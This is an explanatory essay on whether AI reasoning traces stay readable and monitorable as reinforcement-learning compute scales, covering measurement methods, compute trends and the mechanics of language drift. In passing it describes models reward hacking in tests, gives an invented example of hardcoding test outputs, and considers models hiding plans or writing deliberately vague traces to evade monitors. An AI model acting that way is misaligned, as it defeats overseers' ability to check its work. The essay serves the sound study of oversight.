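# Will AI reasoning traces stay readable as reinforcement learning compute grows by orders of magnitude?

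## Reasoning traces, outcome rewards and what readable means

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking or DeepSeek-R1, is a language model that writes out reasoning before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), and ranges from a few lines to thousands of words. Commercial products often show only a summary, but developers and safety researchers read the full text, or have another model read it, because it often shows what the model is about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, cites models that misbehaved in tests and wrote "Let's hack" in the trace.

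This kind of oversight depends on traces staying in language that a reader can follow. Much of the training that produces them rewards only the final result. It is an open question whether traces will stay readable as that training grows by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand, and people who disagree about it often mean different things by "readable".

### From predicting text to earning rewards

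In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a neural network on a very large collection of text until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned from every word of that text, so when it writes out the steps of a sum, it writes them much as people do. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency a strong "natural language prior".

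Developers often add a round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. If the examples include worked steps, the model learns to imitate those too, because training penalizes it for every word it predicts badly.

Reinforcement learning works on results. With a problem that a program can check, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem, say a maths question with a known answer.
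2. It produces several attempts, each one a trace followed by an answer.
3. A program compares each answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

Developers repeat this over a great many problems. RL compute is the computation they use to produce attempts and update the model. The 1 or 0 is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests.

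Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity that this training raises as an expected reward (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward):

R = E[ π(y | x) ], where π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, z is a trace, and π gives the probabilities the model assigns. The trace appears only inside the sum. If a clear trace and a garbled one lead to the right answer equally often, moving probability from the clear one to the garbled one does not change R.

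Training still changes the trace's wording, even though nobody grades it, because the update in step 4 raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, including the tokens of the trace (the policy gradient formula makes this exact). Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the answer. They see an advantage in this, because a trace that isn't rewarded for looking good may contain intentions that a model would keep out of its answers.

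Real training runs don't use outcome rewards alone. Some developers penalise long traces, and rewarding polished final answers can also change how the trace is written, because the same weights produce both.

### Four properties that people confuse

Readability is how well a person or another model can follow the words of a trace. It doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a confused or mistaken trace can be fully readable.

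Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing or about to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The paper stresses that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so the same trace can be more monitorable to a better monitor.

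A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. Researchers cannot observe that computation directly as a line of reasoning, so they infer faithfulness from the model's behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a predictor the model's answer and trace on one question and has it predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The faithfulness score is based on how much the trace improves the prediction.

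Controllability is how often a model can change the form or content of its trace when told to. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, researchers paired over 13,000 tasks with instructions such as writing the trace in lowercase or avoiding a keyword. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI finds the low scores reassuring because a model that cannot avoid a word in its trace when told to may also be unable to hide a plan there.

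A hypothetical example shows how these properties can occur separately. A model has to repair a faulty function, but the test suite checks only the inputs 3 and 5. The model could repair the function, or it could cheat by returning the expected values for those two inputs and leaving the fault in place.

- Readable but not monitorable: "I looked at both files. The approach from last time works here too, so I'll apply it and run the suite." Anyone can follow this, and nobody can tell whether the approach is a repair or a cheat.
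- Monitorable but hard to read: "suite probes 3,5 only. pin 3→7, 5→12. core stays rotted, glint, ship." A person will stumble over it, but the cheat is there for a monitor to flag.
- Readable but not faithful: "The loop stops one item early. I checked by hand and the total came out short, so I'll extend it." Suppose the model in fact copied the edit from a comment in the file, and would have copied any other edit the comment proposed.
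- Faithful but not readable: "12 overshine 7, marrow 5. Marrow holds." Suppose an experimenter changes the 5 to a 6 and the model's result moves with it. The text is then doing real work in the calculation, though a reader has to guess that "marrow" means "result".
- Readable but not controllable: "I must leave out any mention of the tests. Right. The tests only check 3 and 5, so I'll return those values." The developer had told the model to keep the word "tests" out.

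Researchers track controllability even when traces are easy to read, because a model with high controllability could write the vague line about "the approach from last time" on purpose.

Real models show the same separations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes argued coherently for Yes both times. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google DeepMind described the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" but, in the same disclosure, called the model harder to monitor than its predecessors.

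The gap between faithfulness and monitorability is harder to demonstrate. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had a DeepSeek model analyse code for security holes, then suppressed an internal signal associated with the step in which the model identifies a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence, at the border of statistical significance, that the step matters to the answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses exactly right only 42% of the time, although it had the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer. Always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. In one case the jury could read the analysis but lacked the expertise to judge it,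 and accepted a claim about a memory overflow that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

### Three ways to lose a trace

A trace can stop being useful to a reader in different ways, only some of which are caused by its wording. The table shows invented traces for the question "A train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?"

| State of the trace | Invented trace |
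|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 minutes is 1 hour 35. 14:40 plus an hour is 15:40, and 35 more minutes makes 16:15. |
| The words turn strange | Ninety-five folds once, thirty-five leaning. Lantern 15:40, lantern home 16:15. |
| The words shrink to shorthand | 95=1h35; 1440>1540>1615 |
| The model writes less | 16:15. |

Language drift is the movement of traces away from ordinary language during reinforcement learning. Most people picture it as strange wording. Sullivan and Koller reprint lines from a GPT-5 trace that the evaluation organisation METR uncovered, including the phrase "Ear illusions." They also describe a subtler case, in which a small model they trained used ordinary words but mixed up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A reader can miss that kind of drift because each sentence looks normal.

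Shorthand is often recoverable with some effort, provided all the steps are still there. Limits on trace length are an obvious cause.

A model that writes less may still use plain language, but it does more of the work in the network's activations, which the trace doesn't show. OpenAI's researchers expect this share to grow with the size of the model, since a larger network does more computation for each token it writes.

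These losses can occur separately. One training run could produce grammatical traces that omit half their steps, while another could produce long, complete traces in an odd private vocabulary. A forecast that "traces will become unreadable" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which loss they mean.

### How researchers score readability

The cheapest method is to have a capable model judge the traces. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) provides a prompt for a judge to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the trace unaided, with 0 for gibberish and 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer.

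Scoring legibility and coverage separately distinguishes strange words from missing steps. One of the worked examples in the prompt asks for the longest side of a right-angled triangle with legs 3 and 4, and the trace reads only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." It scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. Someone who tracked only legibility would not notice when a model started to skip steps.

Emmons and colleagues checked the judge by damaging good traces, for instance by encoding them or rewriting them in an invented language, and legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. They then scored five models on hard questions, counting only correct answers, and all five averaged 97% or more for legibility.

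Such high averages make a small decline hard to detect, and the choice of judge matters. When the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%, a bigger change than any gap between the five models under the original judge. The rubric also gives 0 to a flawless trace in German if the question was in English, so a score can fall because the model switched languages, even if a bilingual reader could still follow all of it. A judge can also read an ordinary word in its usual sense when the model has come to use it differently.

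A judge also cannot tell whether a trace is illegible because the model has drifted or because it was run badly. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) covers 14 models and reports many illegible traces. Re-running the same code on DeepSeek-R1 through a different hosting company lowered the average illegibility score from 4.3 to 2.3, and Jose accepted that a faulty set-up had contaminated the original figure.

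The other approach tests whether a weaker model can use the trace, instead of relying on opinions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each trace into progressively longer openings and gave these to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which had to continue from each opening and answer the question. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the openings. A second score measures how evenly the useful information is spread along the trace, so a model that gives the answer at the start scores badly.

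GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy of the 12 models (81%) but ranked 11th on transfer utility. Its traces were fairly short and the least repetitive, which suggests that it left out steps a weaker reader needed. Across models, accuracy and transfer utility correlated at −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the best performers ranked lowest, but their table is more mixed. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third on accuracy and ranked first and third on transfer utility. Length explains part of the ranking, since longer traces tended to help the small models more.

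Transfer utility also matters somewhat for oversight. When Phi-3-Mini had to flag maths traces in which researchers had planted an error, the share of its flags that were correct rose with the transfer utility of the model that wrote the trace (a rank correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. The small models did not know enough science to check the claims, however clearly a trace explained them.

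A low transfer score can reflect missing steps, odd wording or a reader model too weak to follow the trace, and the score does not show which. A small model is also a poor substitute for a human reader, who may tire of a long trace that helps the model. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers. Comparing 12 models from different companies cannot show the effect of more reinforcement learning, because the models differ in almost every other way.

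Sullivan and Koller use a variant that comes closer to measuring the wording alone. Their small readers see part of a trace without the question and guess which answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. The readers have no question to solve, so they must rely on the text.

### The question to forecast

Put precisely, the question is how much a readability score changes for each tenfold rise in RL compute, at fixed task difficulty, if nobody trains for readable traces:

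change per tenfold rise = S(10C) − S(C)

C is the RL compute of the smaller run, and S is the score on a fixed set of tasks, with the same scorer and base model throughout. Growth of 10, 100 and 1,000 times is one, two and three tenfold steps, and the change in S may differ from step to step.

Task difficulty has to stay fixed because Jose found that traces became less legible on harder questions. The hosting trouble calls for some caution about that result, but the risk is real. Developers give stronger models harder work, so average legibility across the models' current tasks could fall even if they wrote as before on the old ones.

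If the tasks stay fixed, an improving model may start to solve some of them without writing anything down, and its trace can then be an explanation made up afterwards. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues score only tasks hard enough to require a trace. A sensible test set therefore contains only tasks that the model cannot solve without a trace at either level of compute, with a separate count of the tasks that drop out as it improves. That count measures the loss that comes from the model writing less. Legibility scores on the remaining tasks capture strange wording and the worst of the shorthand, and coverage shows whether steps are missing.

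The condition that nobody trains for readable traces rules out rewards, filters and fine-tuning that favour plain wording, but it allows limits on length. A forecaster should state any such limit, because a tight one can push a model towards shorthand at any level of compute.

Developers often enlarge the base model at the same time as they extend reinforcement learning, so a decline in readability could come from either change. Comparing saved copies of a model from successive stages of one training run avoids this problem. OpenAI researchers tracked monitorability, though not readability, over two of their frontier runs and saw little change, but they warned that much larger runs could turn out differently.

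## How fast reinforcement learning compute is growing

It is hard to say how much larger those runs will get, because developers publish very little about RL compute. Most of what they publish is the ratio of one model's RL compute to that of the model before it. Outside researchers then estimate the absolute amounts, with a good deal of guesswork.

### What developers have disclosed

The best-known ratio comes from OpenAI's launch video for its o3 model, which included a chart showing o3 with ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, thinks it was almost certainly RL compute. The chart includes an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult maths competition. A model with that little total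 compute, including pretraining, would probably do very badly on AIME.

The increase for GPT-5 can only be inferred. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord suggests that reinforcement learning compute grew another tenfold from o3, because o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, and o1 needed about three times as many to match o3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

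*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Because the base model stayed the same, the two Composers come close to the controlled comparison needed to forecast readability. Analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI similarly built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o.

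Another way to express RL compute is as a share of what the developer spent on pretraining.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from Microsoft's technical report |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from GPU-hours that Nvidia disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's paper |
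| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate, assuming about 2 trillion generated tokens |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Ord's reading of a chart in xAI's launch video |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | over 100%, counting all post-training | Cursor's own statement |

The two DeepSeek rows differ by a factor of five, although DeepSeek is unusually open about its training. Part of the gap may be because the rows cover two related models, and one counts GPU-hours while the other counts arithmetic operations. Any plot of readability against RL compute will probably have errors at least this large in its compute estimates.

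Microsoft and Nvidia could use so little reinforcement learning because they first fine-tuned their models on reasoning traces from other companies' models. Nvidia used traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used traces from o3-mini. A low figure in the table can therefore leave out a lot of reinforcement learning done on the model that supplied the traces, and any effect of that training on the wording may pass to the new model through them.

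Companies have disclosed little about reinforcement learning compute in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) charts success rates rising steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, but gives no amount of compute. Meta wrote that for the Muse Spark 1.2 update in August it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). The newest estimates cover all of a company's compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The share that goes to reinforcement learning is not public.

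### How many tenfold steps are left

RL compute could grow very fast at first because it started so small. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Post-training compute then grew perhaps tenfold every four months. Ord estimates that by October 2025, RL compute had grown about a millionfold from its starting level, while the total cost of training had at most doubled.

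The arithmetic changes once reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the bill. If a developer spends r times as much on it as on pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

At r = 0.01, the total rises by 9%. At r = 0.1 it rises by about 80%, and at r = 1, where Ord places Grok 4, it becomes 5.5 times as large. As r grows further, the increase approaches the full factor of ten.

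In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far below r = 1. He concluded that one more tenfold step beyond GPT-5 would end cheap RL scaling. Epoch AI expected much the same. In May 2025 it judged that RL compute could still grow, though probably not by many orders of magnitude, and that its growth rate would fall to that of training compute as a whole, around fourfold a year. In September 2025 it added that the faster pace could not last much more than a year, and a year has now passed.

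If RL compute now grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months and a thousandfold increase takes five years. At threefold a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over six years, and at the earlier pace it would have taken one. These figures assume that budgets keep growing at today's rate, which is far from certain. They also use growth in spending as a proxy for growth in compute, although chips are getting cheaper.

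A developer could increase its reinforcement learning compute faster for a while by moving compute into a single run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. But much of the rest paid for experiments, and a company that cuts them knows less about how to do the large run. A partnership can also increase compute suddenly. Cursor reported that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, but didn't say how much of that was for reinforcement learning.

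A shortage of suitable problems could also limit growth. Reinforcement learning needs problems that are hard enough to teach something and that a program can check, and Epoch AI warns that developers may struggle to find, write or generate enough of them. For agents, each task also needs a working environment, such as a code repository with tests. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the compute cost of one task at $480 in a single run, assuming 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. If the developer reuses the task five times, the compute costs $2,400, so there is little point in saving money by buying a poor task. Mechanize has a commercial interest in selling tasks.

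Returns also diminish. Khatri and colleagues trained models on maths problems in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted this curve to the pass rate on held-out problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value they fitted for their own method, a run has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so most of the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute comes early in that increase.

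That holds for one model and one set of problems. A larger base model has a higher performance ceiling, and in these experiments it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing longer traces also raised the ceiling. A developer whose run plateaus therefore has good reason to change the model, the tasks or the trace length before continuing.

It is hard to tell during a training run when gains will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line, against the logarithm of compute, to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code bent towards a plateau. Meta's steady gains on Muse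 Spark could therefore be the middle of an S-curve.

Ord estimates that RL compute brings low returns. From OpenAI's charts, he calculates that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends taking the RL figure "with a grain of salt". OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis of one chart, there are few data points, and a better training method in Khatri and colleagues' experiments had more than twice the slope of an older one. The dispute matters for readability because developers will not pay for a thousandfold increase in RL compute that brings almost no improvement, and then nobody will see how it would have affected the traces.

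### Where a bigger budget goes

Even an exact figure for RL compute would be a poor measure of the pressure on the trace. The compute that a run spends on producing attempts is roughly

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × computation per token

Updating the model takes additional compute, which also grows with the number of tokens. Compute per token depends mostly on the size of the model. A developer who runs the same programme on a model that needs ten times the compute per token uses ten times the compute in total but gives the model the same number of rewards.

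A hypothetical run has 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. It produces 16,000 rewards, one per attempt. The developer then gets ten times the budget but keeps the same model.

| Use of the budget | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Traces 3 times as long, 3.3 times as many attempts | 1,000 | 53 | 30,000 | 53,000 |
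| Traces 10 times as long | 1,000 | 16 | 100,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 times as many tasks | 10,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 10 passes over the same tasks | 1,000 | 160, in groups of 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Compute grows tenfold in each of the last four rows, but the number of rewards grows tenfold in only two of them. It grows 3.3 times in another, and not at all in the run with very long traces. More attempts at the same task have a separate effect, since they can reveal small advantages of one way of writing over another.

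New tasks and repeated passes produce equally many rewards, but the rewards are not equally useful. In the training methods that Khatri and colleagues study, the model learns from how an attempt compares with the others at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group leaves the model unchanged. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all 16 attempts right in 85% of cases, so most passes over that problem teach it nothing. Khatri and colleagues scaled compute by going over about 53,000 maths problems repeatedly. They got a better final result by permanently dropping any problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%. Using ten times the compute on old tasks can therefore put much less than ten times the pressure on the model, especially late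 in a run. New tasks at the right difficulty keep the rewards mixed, and they also test the model's way of writing on more varied material.

Current trends suggest that longer attempts will use up a large part of future RL compute. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI finding that transcripts are getting about five times longer each year. If training attempts lengthened at that rate while RL compute grew fourfold a year, the number of attempts would fall by a fifth each year. The calculation is crude because agent transcripts include tool calls as well as reasoning, but it shows how a developer could report four times the RL compute while rewarding the model less often.

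Training choices that the compute figure doesn't capture also affect the trace. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning into far fewer tokens, and later lengthened it again as its scores rose. Khatri and colleagues instead controlled length mostly by interrupting overlong traces with a sentence telling the model that time was up, after which it had to answer. Depending on the method, two runs with the same RL compute could easily put very different amounts of pressure on the model to use shorthand.

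### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward also contains very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. A success on a task that the model almost never solves is very informative (6.6 bits at p = 0.01), but it is so rare that the average is still 0.08 bits.

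In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how much information a model can gain from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. Late in pretraining, each token of text offers perhaps 3 bits of new information. With traces of 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning offers at most 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks of a million tokens, the gap grows to a factor of a million or so. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, which conveys more information than pass or fail. And a bit about whether an attempt worked may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an online comment.

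Reinforcement learning can noticeably change a model even when the rewards contain little information. One run by Cheng and colleagues had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million attempts. All the rewards together therefore contained at most 1.6 million bits (about 200 kilobytes), or one bit for every 8,500 of the model's weights. When the researchers sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy, they found that the average number of different strategies per question had fallen from 3.24 to 2.66.

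This is because the bound limits what the model can learn from the rewards, but not how far its behaviour can move. Cheng and colleagues explain their results mainly as reweighting, in which training makes some of the base model's existing strategies more common and others rarer. Choosing among things a model can already do takes little information. If a base model writes in a terse, private-looking shorthand once in 1,000 attempts, ten bits are enough to single out that habit, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Actual training is far less efficient and would need many more attempts, but a large run has more than enough. Each update also changes the probability of every token in an attempt, so one bit can affect 10,000 tokens at once.

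Whether training creates new behaviour is harder to establish. In the same experiment, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time, so the base model may already use many of these strategies.

The rewards could contain enough information for a model to develop its own vocabulary. Specifying a code of 1,000 private words, each with one of 1,000 possible meanings, takes about 10,000 bits, well under 1% of the ceiling in Cheng and colleagues' run. The rewards would not have to specify the code, because many codes would work equally well. The model could adopt one by chance, and the rewards would only have to favour correct answers. The one-bit bound is therefore weak evidence that traces will stay readable.

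Ord guesses that reinforcement learning, because it provides so little information per token, produces deep skill in the areas it trains and little breadth beyond them. If wording changed in the same way, traces might drift on coding and maths but stay ordinary elsewhere. But Cheng and colleagues found that training on maths alone also moved scores in other areas. On many of these tasks, the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same problems moved in opposite directions. Researchers who test for drift would therefore need to score traces on the kinds of task used in training and on other kinds.

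## Why outcome reward lets the language of a trace drift

Whether a larger training run changes how a model writes depends on how each update affects individual words. The policy gradient, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

### One reward for every token

A model writes an attempt one token at a time, so the probability of the whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token. From there, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the update for one question under GRPO, the method that DeepSeek used to train R1:

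update = average over attempts of (r − b) × Σ_t ∇ log π(w_t | x, w_<t)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and b is the average reward of the group of attempts at question x. The token at position t is w_t, and w_<t is all the tokens before it. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more likely at that position. The same advantage, r − b, multiplies the term for every token in the attempt.

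If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, b is 0.25. Every token in a successful attempt then gets an advantage of +0.75, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to "Hmm, okay, let me see". Every token in a failed attempt gets −0.25, including the tokens of a good derivation that ended in a mistake.

The formula has no term for what the tokens mean or how people write. If a successful attempt contains a garbled phrase, the update makes that phrase more likely too. The update also pushes harder on a surprising token than on a predictable one, because the probability of a token that the model already writes 99.9% of the time can barely rise.

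Ordinary language enters the formula only through π, because a pretrained model already produces mostly ordinary text. Developers can also add terms from outside the formula, such as a KL penalty. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open model for writing code, describes adding supervised examples, which made up a third of the data in the reinforcement learning stage. For the model's competitive programming tasks, the reward depended only on format and result, apart from a length penalty that Meta phased out during training. An attempt had to contain exactly one marker closing the reasoning and exactly one block of code, and the code had to pass every test.

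### Two tokens at one position

A toy case shows what this uniform credit does over many attempts. At one place in a trace, a model can write either the ordinary "so" or the odd "lantern", and "lantern" has probability p = 0.001. Its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are about −6.9. If training adjusts the log-odds directly with step size η, an attempt with advantage A changes them by

- η × A × (1 − p) if the attempt contains "lantern"
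- −η × A × p if it contains "so"

One success with "lantern" raises the log-odds of "lantern" 999 times as much as one success with "so" lowers them, but "so" appears 999 times as often. If both words lead to the right answer equally often, these changes cancel on average.

In any actual run they cancel imperfectly, because attempts succeed or fail for reasons that have nothing to do with this word. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into a part due to the token itself and a part due to all the others, which is much noisier in long attempts. The log-odds of "lantern" therefore take a random walk. After T attempts, the typical distance from the start is

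spread ≈ η × σ × √(T × p(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, 0.5 for a pass-or-fail task that the model solves half the time.

Now suppose that attempts with "lantern" succeed slightly more often, by a margin d. Each attempt then adds η × d × p(1 − p) on average. This push grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only with its square root, so selection overtakes noise at about

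T ≈ σ² / (d² × p(1 − p))

For d = 0.01, or one extra success per hundred attempts, the formula gives about 2.5 million attempts. Cheng and colleagues' run had about 1.6 million. The step size cancels out because it scales the noise and the signal equally.

Solving for d gives the smallest advantage that a run of a given size can pick out.

| Attempts | Smallest advantage, if p = 0.001 | Smallest advantage, if p = 0.1 |
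|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 percentage point | 0.1 points |
| 25 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| 250 million | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 2.5 billion | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |

With 100 times as many attempts, training can select for advantages one-tenth the size. A quirk of wording that makes one attempt in a thousand succeed that would otherwise fail would be too small to distinguish from noise in the run with 2.5 million attempts, but the run with 250 million would start to select it. If traces get longer, though, 100 times as much RL compute may produce far fewer than 100 times as many attempts.

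Making the word common also takes more attempts than overtaking the noise. With a step size of 0.01, 2.5 million attempts would typically raise "lantern" from 0.1% to about 0.13%, and reaching 50% would take about 10 million.

The toy case gives "lantern" its own parameter, whereas a real network uses the same weights in many contexts and can learn one habit from evidence at thousands of positions. The formulas for the spread and the crossover hold p fixed. The toy case also keeps d constant, although the value of an odd word depends on how the model reads it later. It leaves out the clipping that GRPO usually applies to each update, which limits how far a single step can move a token's probability. If the model never samples the odd word, no evidence about it accumulates. The toy case therefore shows how drift scales with the number of attempts, but it cannot predict when a particular model's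 traces will become hard to read.

### Undirected drift between equally good wordings

When d is zero, only the random walk remains. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) compares this to the language of people isolated on an island, which changes over the centuries without becoming better suited to the island.

Undirected drift should grow with the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundredfold increase in attempts would make the spread ten times as wide. It should affect common wordings first. The log-odds between two phrases that the model uses equally often spread about 16 times as fast as those of a one-in-a-thousand word. The drift slows once one wording dominates, because p(1 − p) shrinks, where p is the probability of that wording, and the model tends to keep using it. A reader would first notice pet phrases, which do little harm. Readability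 suffers more if a familiar word gradually changes meaning.

Since the direction is random, the language of separate runs should drift in different directions. Sullivan and Koller tested this by training each of three small models five times with different random seeds. Each trained model then guessed answers from partial traces written by the other four runs of the same model. The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at this than those trained to imitate written solutions, even when the runs being compared were about equally accurate. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern.

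Undirected drift is probably not the whole explanation. If the wordings were equally good, a developer could insist on plain language without losing performance, but 1a3orn points out that there does seem to be some loss. DeepSeek, for example, reported slightly worse performance when it rewarded R1 for sticking to one language.

### Tokens that accompanied success

The vestigial reasoning hypothesis holds that some odd text survives in traces because it was there when the model succeeded. 1a3orn calls such text "spandrels" and compares it to the red socks an athlete wears to every important game after winning a few in them. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning and the attempt succeeds, the update reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning.

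This is true of any single attempt, but text that accompanies success won't necessarily spread. Suppose the model repeats the word after half of its good pieces of reasoning. The attempts without the repetition succeed just as often, and each of those successes makes the repetition less likely. Over many attempts the increases and decreases cancel, as they do for "lantern", so the hypothesis holds only if something keeps useless text in the traces.

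One possibility is that training on a task stops before the pushes have cancelled. Once the model solves a problem in every attempt, all advantages are zero, and whatever habits it has by then remain. Another is that, because weights are shared, a change that makes careful checking more common may also make the repeated word more common if both depend on the same features of the network.

The text may also help the model indirectly. 1a3orn suggests that filler could push a stale line of thought further back in the context and let the model start afresh. For the illegible traces in his 14-model study, Jose favours the related explanation that the odd tokens carry no reasoning but help to trigger it.

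Meta saw something like this when it trained CWM. According to its report, as quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. It could become more common later, after some gibberish attempts had succeeded, particularly on software engineering tasks. Attempts at these tasks can be very long, so one reward covers many tokens that had nothing to do with the result.

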